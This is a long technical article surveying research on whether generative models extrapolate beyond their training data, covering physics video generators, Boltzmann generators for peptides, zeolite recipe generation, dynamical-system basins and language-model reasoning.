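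The order probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball alters nearly all of its pixels, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. Kang and colleagues tested this idea with a ball and a ring, since filling in a ring changes many pixels. The model no longer always preserved colour over shape, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. The order is therefore not fixed, though it stayed the same when they replaced the compressor with one from another video generator, CogVideo.

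### Did the models learn no rule at all?

Kang and colleagues conclude that their models failed to abstract general physical rules. The errors outside the training range show that the models had not learned a rule that holds at every speed. They are weaker evidence that the models had learned no rule, since a model can follow a law closely within a limited range. Within the training range, the models performed about as well at speeds that were not in the training data as at speeds that were.

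The experiments with colour and shape also allowed the models to learn a shortcut. If every training ball is red and every training square is blue, "objects keep their shape" and "blue objects are square" fit the data equally well. When Kang and colleagues varied size and velocity continuously instead of using two extreme values, the model kept both correct in most unseen combinations. When all the balls were red, which removed colour as a misleading cue, the model predicted size and speed accurately.

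A model may also generate a wrong video because it does not use relevant information it has. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three pretrained video generators on the falling-ball videos from this experiment and recorded their internal activations. They fitted a linear formula to predict the ball's starting position and speed from those activations. It accounted for at least 99% of the variation in position and, depending on the model, 88% to more than 99% of the variation in speed. This shows that the activations contain the quantities a law of motion needs. It doesn't show that the generators apply the law, as Esmati and colleagues acknowledge, and the input videos already showed the correct motion.

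Stronger evidence about the cause comes from changing the architecture. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, used the same simulator to train a diffusion model like the ones above and a new model that has part of mechanics built in. The new model reduces each frame to a set of coordinates and works out their velocities and accelerations from three frames. A small network then predicts only the change in acceleration, f, and fixed arithmetic does the rest:

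new acceleration = old acceleration + f  
new velocity = old velocity + new acceleration  
new position = old position + new velocity

If f is zero, the acceleration stays constant, so steady motion and free fall are correct at any speed. The network has to learn only the cases where acceleration changes, such as collisions.

Across five kinds of motion, the diffusion model's average position error rose from 0.069 inside the training range to 0.369 outside it. The new model's error rose from 0.044 to 0.057. After collisions, which need the learned part, the new model's error rose from 0.063 to 0.104, while the diffusion model's rose from 0.070 to 0.333. When Li, Liu and colleagues removed the built-in arithmetic and let the network predict the next coordinates directly, the average error outside the range was 0.273.

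The result shows that the training videos contained enough information for a model with a suitable inductive bias to succeed. The diffusion models failed on the same kind of data because their inductive biases favoured a different fit. The result does not show that a generator can discover mechanics from videos, because these are single runs with simple objects and the designers supplied much of the law.

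### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues also tested unseen combinations, in busier scenes where objects fall, collide, roll and tip over. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks. They called each of the 70 possible sets of four a template. They kept ten templates for testing and trained the generator on 6, 30 or 60 of the rest, with 100,000 videos per template. All objects started at rest, so the generator received only the first frame. Ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics.

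| Model | Templates in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar templates | Implausible, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million parameters | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The share of implausible videos for unseen templates fell from 67% to 10%, and the larger model did better than the smaller one. The test included only 100 videos from unseen templates, so the last drop, from 18% to 10%, is less certain than the first. The combinations were also new only in a limited sense, because even the six templates in the smallest set included every pair of object types.

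The number of videos rose along with the number of templates, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effects of variety and volume. Two other results suggest that variety mattered more. With only six templates, 97% of the generated videos of familiar templates were already plausible, so 100,000 videos seem to be enough to learn one template. In the image tests with a fixed budget, adding combinations helped, but adding more images of each did not. Training on 60 templates with 10,000 videos each would test this directly, because the total would stay at 0.6 million.

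Smaller experiments tested whether the models could combine what they had seen in separate videos. In one, the training videos contained either a moving blue square and a still red ball, or a red ball bouncing off a wall and a still blue square. The model correctly generated videos in which both moved at once. But when the training videos of bounces never included a red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision. Some other errors were unavoidable, because when a ball and a gap differ in width by about a pixel, the first frame does not show whether the ball will fit through.

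### Predicting the effects of actions

A robot needs a world model that predicts the results of its actions. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACWM-Phys*, tested such models in eight simulated environments. The generator receives the first frame and a list of actions, such as the movements of a pusher or of an arm's joints, and produces the video that should follow. They trained a separate diffusion model of about 200 million parameters from scratch for each environment, on 1,000 to 1,987 episodes. As in the experiment with the balls, they controlled all the training data except the data used to pretrain the compressor.

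The table lists the mean squared pixel error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Environment | Change outside the training distribution | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | Targets in the corners | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Pushing cubes | New positions or numbers of cubes | 2.92 | 2.95 |
| Pushing a rope | Length of 3.1 m instead of 2.0 to 2.8 m | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Pouring water | More or less water | 2.63 | 3.49 |
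| Stacking cubes | New directions for placing the cube | 5.52 | 7.00 |
| Pushing sand | More sand | 0.52 | 1.53 |
| Moving a cloth | New cloth sizes | 10.67 | 23.82 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | Larger workspace | 1.43 | 6.56 |

The model did well on the simplest mechanisms and badly on cloth and the seven-joint arm. But an average over all pixels can hide errors, because most of the picture stands still. Xue and colleagues also calculated an error that gives more weight to moving regions. By that measure, the rope's error rose almost fivefold and the two-link arm's by more than half, while the error for cubes fell, which suggests that the new cube scenes were easier. Water, sand and cubes sometimes disappeared from the generated videos, as objects did in the unseen templates.

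These results differ from those of Kang and colleagues on the effect of scale. When Xue and colleagues increased the model from about 200 to 800 million parameters, the robot arm's error fell by 19% inside the training distribution and by 32% outside it. The reductions for cloth were 7% and 16%. Larger models may help more when the motion is complicated and the training set is small. But pixel error also falls when the drawing is sharper, so it measures motion less directly than velocity error does. Even the largest model's error for the arm was almost four times as high outside the distribution as inside.

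### A lamp in an earthquake

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) most clearly challenges the view that video generators imitate the nearest training case. The team studied a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes in an earthquake. They fine-tuned six pretrained video generators on 5,206 simulated videos, using only the ordinary training loss. Each generator receives a first frame and the ceiling's movement, and produces 12 seconds of video in 2-second steps. Before fine-tuning, none of the six could make the lamp swing normally.

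Instead of relying on one overall error, Li, Wang and colleagues checked three features of a pendulum's motion. The lamp should swing most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency, and all six generators reproduced this. It should move along an arc, and five did. Finally, large swings should take longer than small ones. For a maximum angle θ₀ in radians, the period is approximately

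T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16),

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing. Between 10 and 60 degrees, the exact period grows by 7.1%. Five generators reproduced this effect after receiving 2 seconds of correct motion, although it accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos. Large swings were rare in training but not absent, so this was a test of learning from weak evidence more than of extrapolation.

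Li, Wang and colleagues tested extrapolation by varying the length of the pendulum. The training lamps had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the test included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. For each generated video, they found the length that best explained the motion. For three generators, this length was outside the training range on the correct side in all 36 fits, and for a fourth in at least 33, so these generators did not simply reproduce the closest training length. The best generator, Wan, had a median error of at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away.

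The pendulum test went less far beyond the training data than the ball experiment did. A pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, so the new periods were only 7% to 8% outside the training range, while the fastest ball moved 50% faster than any in training.

Pretraining seems to have helped the models generalise. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained two models without a pretrained generator on the same videos. These had about half Wan's error on familiar cases, but their lengths extrapolated correctly in only 14 to 18 of the 36 fits. When a scene contained three lamps, both models merged them into a single object in the middle, where every training lamp had hung. All six pretrained generators kept the lamps separate.

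Li, Wang and colleagues did not control the pretraining videos, which may have included pendulums of many lengths, so their experiment is not a strict test of extrapolation. Pretraining is also not always enough for extrapolation. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion on uniform motion and got an error of 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, both worse than for a model trained from scratch. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, fine-tuned another pretrained generator, OpenSora, and found that its acceleration error nearly doubled for higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps. Further training with rewards for Newtonian motion reduced the errors both inside and outside the training range.

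The lamp also shows how a generator can fail even though it has learned a law. When Li, Wang and colleagues started from a single picture of the lamp held at 60 degrees, two of the generators left it motionless. When given 2 seconds of correct motion ending in the same position, both made it swing with nearly the right period. They could continue the motion but could not infer from one unfamiliar picture that the lamp was about to fall. Something similar may have happened with the balls, since velocity error does not show whether a model got an unfamiliar speed wrong or got it right and then broke the law.

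Brief events were harder to generate than steady swinging. An extension tested a block rocking on the floor. The block should lose some of its angular speed at each impact, but in the generated videos it lost at most 31% of the correct amount.

### Released video models

Other tests measure how well released video generators follow physics, without controlling their training data. In *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), human raters gave the best of eight models 3.28 out of 5. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) used measurements instead of such ratings. Eight models each generated four videos of each of 40 simple experiments from a first frame and a prompt, for a total of 1,280 videos.

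Each experiment has a relation that a program can check without knowing the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels before landing at the same height. A language model that can process video also rates from 0 to 100 whether the objects stay consistent and the required event is visible. The total score is

S = 0.15C + 0.85P,

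where C is the consistency rating and P the score for physics. P counts as zero if C is below 80. On animations made to obey the laws, the physics score averaged 97.5, so the measurements themselves work well on clean videos.

Of the eight models, Seedance 2.5 scored highest, at 57.8, and the weakest scored 18.8. In free fall, the distance fallen should grow with the square of the time. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, but the average score was only 26.6, and up to 15 of those points came from consistency. All eight models scored above 93 on connected vessels, where the water should settle at the same level in every vessel.

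These scores are consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that videos can look convincing and still break simple laws. They are not evidence about extrapolation, because videos of falling objects are common in training data. The low scores for free fall suggest a more basic problem with familiar motion, which the small models trained on simulated balls reproduced almost perfectly. Impacts were difficult here too, and no model scored above 26.1 when one ball struck another of equal mass.

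## Do scientific generators transfer to unseen systems?

Researchers need to know the correct motion to judge a generated video of colliding balls. They can check generated shapes of a molecule differently, because a formula can give the energy of any arrangement of its atoms. From the energies of two shapes, researchers can work out how probable one is relative to the other, even for a molecule that nobody has simulated.

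### Boltzmann generators

A molecule constantly bends and twists. At a fixed temperature, it takes the shape x with probability density

p(x) = exp(−u(x)) / Z,

where u(x) is the shape's energy divided by the temperature in suitable units, and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. This is the Boltzmann distribution. A set of formulas called a force field gives u(x), but Z is out of reach for all but the simplest molecules.

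Researchers usually use molecular dynamics to find out how often a molecule takes each shape. This method simulates the atoms' motion in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A molecule can stay within one group of similar shapes for a microsecond or more, which takes about a billion steps or more to simulate. Researchers also have to run a new simulation for every new molecule.

A Boltzmann generator, as Tan, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Equilibrium Sampling with Sequential Boltzmann Generators*, describe it, instead pairs a generative model with a correction. The model proposes many shapes at once and gives the density q(x) with which it produces each of them. Every shape then receives the weight

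w = exp(−u(x)) / q(x),

which is low for shapes that the model produces too often and high for those it produces too rarely. To estimate the average of some property φ, such as the distance between the molecule's ends, researchers calculate Σwφ/Σw. A constant factor in all the weights cancels out, so they do not need Z.

Suppose a molecule has shape A 75% of the time and shape B 25% of the time, but the model proposes each equally often. Each copy of A then gets a weight of 1.5, and each copy of B gets 0.5. Among 1,000 proposals, the 500 copies of A have a total weight of 750 and the 500 copies of B have a total weight of 250, which restores the correct proportions.

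Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, distinguishes this task from ordinary generative modelling, where the target distribution is unknown and must be learned from examples. Here the target is known up to a constant, so samples from an imperfect model can be corrected to give the right averages. This is guaranteed only as the number of proposals grows without limit. With a finite number, accuracy depends on how closely the model's distribution matches the target. The correction also recovers only the distribution defined by the force field, including any errors in it.

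### Effective sample size and its blind spot

Very uneven weights mean that a few proposals determine the whole estimate. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of proposals if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. In the example above, it is 1,000²/(500 × 1.5² + 500 × 0.5²) = 800, or 80% of the proposals.

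The effective sample size is calculated only from shapes that the model has proposed, so it can be high even when the model misses part of the distribution. If a molecule has two equally likely shapes and the model reproduces one perfectly but never produces the other, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100%. The calculation requires no samples from the target, so it still seems to avoid the circularity that Demirel and colleagues found in the usual measures of image quality.

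Giving the missing shape a tiny probability does not help much. If the model produces it once in a million proposals, a run of 10,000 will miss it 99% of the time and get a nearly perfect score. In the rare run that includes it once, that proposal has a million times the weight of each of the others, so it carries 99% of the total weight and the effective sample size drops to about 1. Researchers commonly remove the 0.2% of proposals with the largest weights, because numerical errors can also produce huge weights. In this run they would remove 20 proposals, including the only one with the missing shape.

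In *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators*, Rehman, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used as a test. The reweighted samples included a rare group of shapes after 110 passes through the training data but not after 370, even though the effective sample size had improved. The training set contained repeated copies of these rare shapes, and the model had apparently memorised them. Its density q for those exact shapes became extremely high, which made their weights very small.

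A low effective sample size is therefore a useful warning, but a high one does not show that the generator has found every important shape. To check that, researchers need a long simulation of the target or another independent source of its shapes.

### Two generators and unseen peptides

Peptides are short chains of amino acids, which are called residues once linked. *Amortized Sampling with Transferable Normalizing Flows* (Tan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator called Prose on simulations of 21,700 peptides with two to eight residues. Prose is a 285-million-parameter normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into atom positions and gives the exact probability density of each result. It is conditioned on the peptide's sequence, supplied as the type of every atom and residue, the residues' positions in the chain and the chain's length.

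Rehman and colleagues trained ROBIN, an autoregressive model with 132 million parameters, on the same collection. ROBIN generates coordinates one at a time, each based on the earlier ones. For each coordinate, it picks one of 8,192 narrow intervals and then a random point within that interval.

The tests used 30 unseen sequences of each length. The researchers simulated each peptide for 5 microseconds to obtain reference shapes for scoring, but neither generator received any simulated shapes of these peptides.

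The scores are Wasserstein-2 distances, and lower is better. To calculate one, a program matches generated shapes with reference shapes to minimise the average squared difference, then takes the square root. The table gives three versions. The first compares energies, which are very sensitive to small errors in atom positions. The second compares the angles of the peptide's backbone. The third uses the two combinations of distances and angles that change most slowly in the simulation, which help separate its long-lived groups of shapes.

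| Residues | Proposals | Generator | Energy | Backbone angles | Slow motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | Prose | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 10,000 | ROBIN | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 200,000 | Prose | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 200,000 | ROBIN | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 10,000 | Prose | 10.04 | 2.46 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 10,000 | ROBIN | 4.25 | 2.33 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 200,000 | Prose | 9.36 | 2.02 | 0.96 |
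| 8 | 200,000 | ROBIN | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.88 |

On eight-residue systems, ROBIN's energy error was about 60% lower than Prose's, but ROBIN was only slightly better on the other two measures. On four-residue systems, Prose was better on most measures.

Prose's effective sample size fell from 19% of proposals for two-residue peptides to 7.1% for four residues and 1.1% for eight. At eight residues, 10,000 proposals were equivalent to about 110 independent samples. Rehman and colleagues did not use this measure for their main comparisons, partly because models can score higher on it by missing some of a peptide's shapes.

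Reweighting was essential for realistic energies. Before it, the energy distance for Prose was above a billion because some proposed shapes had extremely high energies, as happens when atoms nearly overlap. Reweighting gives such shapes almost no weight. But it cannot add shapes that the model never proposes, and for eight residues it left the distance for backbone angles unchanged at 2.46.

The generators still explored new molecules much faster than a fresh simulation. For one unseen four-residue peptide, the 5-microsecond reference simulation visited four long-lived groups of shapes. A simulation limited to a million energy calculations stayed in one group, while Prose found all four with the same number of calculations. That comparison leaves out the computation used for the training simulations, which covered 4.3 milliseconds of molecular motion, but later users do not have to repeat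 them.

The scores for eight residues are harder to interpret. The backbone has 14 angles, so a distance of 2.02 corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 31 degrees per angle. Even a perfect generator would show some mismatch, because two finite samples from the same distribution never match exactly. Rehman and colleagues also warn that even the reference simulations, about five billion steps long, may not have visited all groups of shapes in the right proportions. In shorter simulations of these peptides, they saw the first jumps between groups only after about ten million steps.

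Averages over 30 peptides also hide large differences between them. All the generators did poorly on the energies of the sequence KRRGFFLE, where each letter stands for an amino acid. Rehman and colleagues found that strongly charged sequences were especially difficult, because even a small movement of a charged group can change the energy a lot.

### How new is an unseen sequence?

The 20 standard amino acids can form 160,000 sequences of length four and 25.6 billion of length eight. The training set contained 1,500 of length four and 10,000 of length eight. If we treat these training sequences as the support, almost every possible sequence of either length lies outside it.

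But Tan, Hassan and colleagues chose the training sequences by drawing amino acids uniformly at random, so any sequence of a given length could have appeared. The test sequences therefore lie inside the support of the training distribution, and are new only in that the training sample did not include them.

The unseen sequences are also new combinations of familiar parts, much like the unseen pairings of shape and colour in the image tests. Among 10,000 random sequences of length eight, each amino acid appears about 500 times at each position. Any two neighbours appear together about 25 times at a given position, and any three in a row appear about seven or eight times across all positions. The result is still impressive, because distant residues can touch when the chain folds, so the shapes of short pieces do not determine the shape of the whole.

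Training on more sequences did not always help: when Tan, Hassan and colleagues trained Prose on about half of them, the distance for slow motions in eight-residue peptides was lower than with the full set. Simulating each training peptide for longer did improve that measure. The team cautions that Prose may not have trained long enough to benefit from all the data, so the experiment does not show that sequence variety is unimportant.

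A stricter test would leave a chosen combination out of the training data altogether. An older training set happens to do this, since none of its peptides begin with the amino acid proline. Tan, Hassan and colleagues excluded such peptides when they evaluated the two generators trained on this set, so the published scores cannot show whether either generator had learned how proline behaves at the start of a chain.

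### Longer chains, new chemistry and higher temperatures

Prose was trained only on peptides of up to eight residues, so longer ones test whether it can extrapolate. Tan, Hassan and colleagues tried it on one peptide with nine residues and on chignolin, a tiny protein with ten.

| Peptide | Effective sample size | Energy | Backbone angles | Slow motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 30, eight residues | 1.1% | 10.0 | 2.46 | 0.99 |
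| One with nine residues | 0.49% | 23.8 | 3.85 | 1.94 |
| Chignolin, ten residues | 0.01% | 832.6 | 4.35 | 1.25 |

An effective sample size of 0.01% means that 10,000 proposals are equivalent to one independent sample from the target distribution. Two existing generators did better than Prose on chignolin's energy and slow motions but worse on its backbone angles.

These are only two molecules, and chignolin's hairpin fold makes it difficult for reasons other than its length. But this kind of generator can model it. Tan, Bose and colleagues' earlier model, which uses a similar architecture, reached an energy distance of about 11 after training on chignolin itself, and a model of the same kind as ROBIN reached about 8. The figures come from separate tests, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the missing training data mattered a great deal.

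Further training Prose on its own reweighted proposals reduced the energy distance for chignolin from 833 to 276. This step required no simulated examples because the energy function supplied the information, but it was not zero-shot transfer. The distance for backbone angles did not improve. Choosing among its own proposals does little to help a model find shapes that it rarely proposes.

A chemically new molecule would be harder still. Prose looks up each residue type in a table of learned values, which has no trained entry for amino acids outside the standard 20. Prose's designers state that it relies on the target belonging to the chemical space of peptides. If a force field covers the new molecule, researchers can still calculate the weights, and very uneven weights would indicate a poor match.

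Results at unseen temperatures were more encouraging. All the training simulations ran at 310 kelvin, about body temperature, but Tan, Hassan and colleagues also tested one unseen peptide at up to 800 kelvin. The Boltzmann formula gives the change in probabilities with temperature, so the correct weights are easy to calculate. Weighting ordinary proposals this way quickly gave inaccurate energies. Widening the starting noise to match the new temperature helped considerably, without retraining.

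That adjustment would be exact if Prose were a volume-preserving flow. Because it isn't, the adjustment only improves the proposals, and the weights must still correct them. Here, too, the designers supplied much of the rule that made extrapolation possible. They expect accurate transfer to lower temperatures to require further work on the method.

### Recipes for porous crystals

Many scientific generators have no energy function to check their output. *DiffSyn* (Pan, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion model to propose recipes for zeolites, porous crystals that serve as catalysts and filters. Given the desired crystal structure and an organic molecule that acts as a template for its pores, the model generates the ingredient proportions, temperature and heating time. The training and test data came from 23,961 recipes published between 1966 and 2021.

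For their main test, Pan and colleagues trained on 1,856 pairs of zeolite and template and reserved another 464. Either member of a test pair could still appear in training with a different partner, so many of the test pairs were unseen combinations. The average Wasserstein distance between generated and published recipes was 0.42. It rose about 7%, to 0.45, on the test pairs whose zeolite and template were both absent from training.

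This is good evidence that DiffSyn does not need to have seen the exact zeolite or template, but weaker evidence that it can extrapolate. DiffSyn receives measurements such as pore size and molecular volume, and an unseen zeolite can have values well inside the training range. Recipes for different zeolites also have much in common, partly because chemists prefer round numbers such as 150°C. Copying the recipes of the most similar training pair would be a natural baseline for this test. A split that withheld the largest pores or the bulkiest templates would test extrapolation more directly.

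Published recipes are also an incomplete reference, because a generated recipe can work even if nobody has published anything like it. No calculation comparable to the peptide weights can show whether it works, so Pan and colleagues tried some of DiffSyn's suggestions in the laboratory. They asked it for recipes for a zeolite called UFI, using a template that the literature had not paired with UFI, and made the zeolite four times. The product had a silicon-to-aluminium ratio of 19.0, the highest yet recorded for UFI, which should make it more stable when heated.

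The chemists adapted DiffSyn's suggestions. Most of the generated temperatures were between 100 and 150°C, but the chemists chose a less common suggestion of 175°C to speed up the reaction and avoid a competing crystal. They also added a second organic template and small seed crystals of UFI. The experiment shows that DiffSyn's suggestions were useful to experts, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how often its recipes would work without expert help or whether very different recipes would have failed.

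### Basins that the data never visit

The peptide generators can learn from thousands of related molecules. A model trained on a single system has less information. Göring, Hess and colleagues proved in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) that data from one part of such a system can leave its behaviour elsewhere undetermined.

They studied dynamical systems, in which a rule f gives the rate of change of the current state x. Such a system often settles into an attractor, which may be a resting point, a repeating cycle or something more complicated. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. For example, a model neuron can have one basin that leads to rest and another that leads to repeated firing.

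Data from some starting values may not determine how a system behaves from others. Suppose a single number x changes at the rate x − x³. Any positive starting value then moves towards 1, and any negative one towards −1. A second rule is the same for positive x but uses x − x³/4 for negative x, so negative values move towards −2. The two formulas meet smoothly at zero, and no trajectory that starts above zero ever goes below it. Both rules therefore perfectly fit any amount of data from positive starting values.

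Göring and colleagues' theorem generalises this to systems with several attractors, under a technical condition on the unobserved region, and allows the model to be any rule with a continuous first derivative. Infinitely many such rules have zero error in the observed basins and an error above some fixed positive amount in the unobserved one. The result does not depend on the training loss. It doesn't mean every model must fail, because the correct rule also fits the observed basins.

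Knowing the form of the rule can remove the ambiguity. Suppose we know that the rate has the form ax + bx³. Observing a rate of 0.375 at x = 0.5 and −6 at x = 2 gives two equations, whose only solution is a = 1 and b = −1. Data from positive x therefore determine the rate at negative x too.

A second theorem gives the general condition for models built from a list of candidate terms, such as x and x³. If the list includes the right terms, one trajectory is enough to determine the rule everywhere, unless that trajectory satisfies an algebraic equation that makes different combinations of terms look the same. For example, if every observed point lies on the circle x² + y² = 1, the term x² + y² is indistinguishable from the constant 1. When Göring and colleagues left out a cubic term that the true system needed, the fitted rule was at best correct locally. But a very long list can make the rule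 ambiguous again.

Experiments in 2024 tested three common types of neural model on the Duffing system, an oscillator with two attractors. Each type was trained 50 times on four trajectories from one attractor's basin. The models reproduced the training trajectories but failed to generalise properly to the other basin, however much data they received from the first. The same architectures could learn both basins when the training data covered both, so they had enough capacity.

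Göring and colleagues then took 20 models that already worked in both basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from only one basin. The error in that basin hardly changed, but the error in the other became about 20 times as large. An analysis of the loss suggests that without data from the second basin, fewer parameter changes increase the loss, so training can drift from a correct solution to one that fails there.

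Each of these models learned from a single system, so the experiments do not rule out that training on many related systems could favour the right behaviour in an unobserved basin. The peptide results give some reason to expect this, since Prose found several long-lived groups of shapes in a molecule for which it had no simulated examples.

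## Do language models go beyond their training distribution?

Language models learn from far more varied examples than the generators of discs, videos and peptides, so it is much harder to tell what their training left out. The softmax gives every possible text some probability, so a language model's support includes every text and can't serve as a boundary. The support of the training data is also hard to use as a boundary, because developers rarely disclose the full training text, and it is so large that a supposedly new question may closely resemble something in it, as happens with zero-shot image benchmarks.

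A more useful boundary is the model's empirical support, meaning the outputs that it produces with a non-negligible chance in k samples. Let p be the probability that one sample is an output of a certain kind, such as a correct solution to a given equation. The chance of getting at least one in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The minimum value of p depends on the choice of k and the cutoff. If k is 1,000 samples and the cutoff is a 50% chance, p must be at least about one in 1,400. If k is a million, the minimum falls to about one in 1.4 million for the same cutoff.

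The definition refers to kinds of output because any particular long text is improbable. If a model picked each of 200 words with probability one half, the exact text would have a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰, even if it were an ordinary answer.

Empirical support describes what a model produces, not what its training data contained. Even a base model, meaning a model before any further training, may produce solutions that appear nowhere in its training text. Whether a model goes beyond its training data is therefore a separate question from whether further training takes it beyond the base model.

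### Functions absent from pretraining

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) describes an early controlled test that used numbers instead of text. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences that alternated inputs x with their values f(x). Each sequence used a different function f, and the model had to predict the next value from the earlier examples. Learning a new task from examples in the input, with no further training, is called in-context learning.

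One model was trained on an even mix of linear functions with 20 non-zero coefficients and linear functions with only two. On new functions from either class, it did about as well as a model trained on that class alone. Models trained on only one class did poorly on the other.

Another model, trained on straight lines and cosine waves, learned to continue both. But when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable only if one of the two dominated, and erratic if both contributed substantially. The model handled fairly rare wave frequencies but failed at extreme ones, which appeared in at most about 100 of the billion training sequences.

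Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the pretraining data than on a general inductive bias. Their models had only 9.5 million parameters and were not trained on text, so the results are weak evidence about current language models.

### Reasoning step by step

Many language models now use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering. This could help them with new problems, because these may break down into familiar steps.

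*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models trained from scratch on strings of letters. One operation, R, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, S, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, such as RS (R followed by S), and the training examples included the intermediate string.

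| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct reasoning | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |
| SR | RS | 0% | 100% |

The models got everything right on familiar pairs. In the first two rows, they wrote the correct intermediate step but then gave the wrong answer, apparently because they followed the most similar pair from training. In the last two rows, they wrote the wrong intermediate step but still got the right answer, because R and S give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. These errors resemble those of the video generators, which imitated the nearest training case.

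After training on four-letter strings, the models also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. Models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly, and two larger pretrained models showed the same trends after fine-tuning on this kind of data.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, but their training sets contained very little evidence that the operations were separate. In the first row, S appears only before or after R, so the data fit a rule that S never occurs twice. Image generators also did poorly on new combinations when they had seen each shape in only about two colours. With a little further training, Zhao and colleagues' models quickly learned an unseen pair of operations, even when it made up only about 0.015% of the new examples. Their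 experiment shows that writing out steps does not by itself produce general rules, but a model trained on thousands of operations might still learn them. Their theory does not rule this out, because its total variation bound allows any error rate when the training and test supports are disjoint.

### Writing unfamiliar programs

A later experiment used a much more varied training set that was still fully known. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) listed about 7 million short arithmetic programs, each with one input and up to six operations, such as addition, division or taking a sine. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced all of them. Each model trained on a million programs.

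The team placed the programs on two maps, one grouping them by behaviour (the shape of the graph of their outputs) and the other by structure (how their operations fit together). On each map, the team trained the models on programs from the 80% closest to the centre and tested extrapolation on the outer 20%.

The models solved 13.1% of the problems both inside and outside the training region, so unfamiliar behaviour made no difference to their success rate. Unfamiliar structure lowered the rate from 18.8% to 13.0%, and from 41.6% to 30.5% with ten attempts per problem. The models could therefore often combine familiar structures to produce an unfamiliar curve, but had more trouble when the original program had an unfamiliar structure.

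Voigt and colleagues describe this as a severe difficulty with extrapolation, although the models kept about 70% of their success rate. The true effect of novelty could be smaller than the drop suggests, because programs far from the centre may be harder to write anyway. It could also be larger, because any program with the right outputs counted as correct, so a model could sometimes solve a problem from the outer region by writing an equivalent program with a familiar structure.

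The choice of training programs also mattered when the training support stayed the same. Models trained on programs chosen to cover many behaviours solved 30.5% of the problems in a test set chosen the same way, but only about 10% in two other test sets. Models trained on a mix that was diverse in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% in each of the three. Larger models did better throughout, but the gap for unfamiliar structures remained. None of these models wrote out intermediate reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether that would have helped.

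### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Many recent language models go through a further training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Because the method rewards only solutions that the model produces, it cannot easily teach a completely unfamiliar one directly. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct solution on each attempt, 1,000 attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of including one.

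Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k tries. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of tries and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of tries and B in none. Its pass@1 rises from 6% to 45% because it solves A more reliably, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because it no longer solves B.

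Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but in mathematics the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a collection of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 tries.

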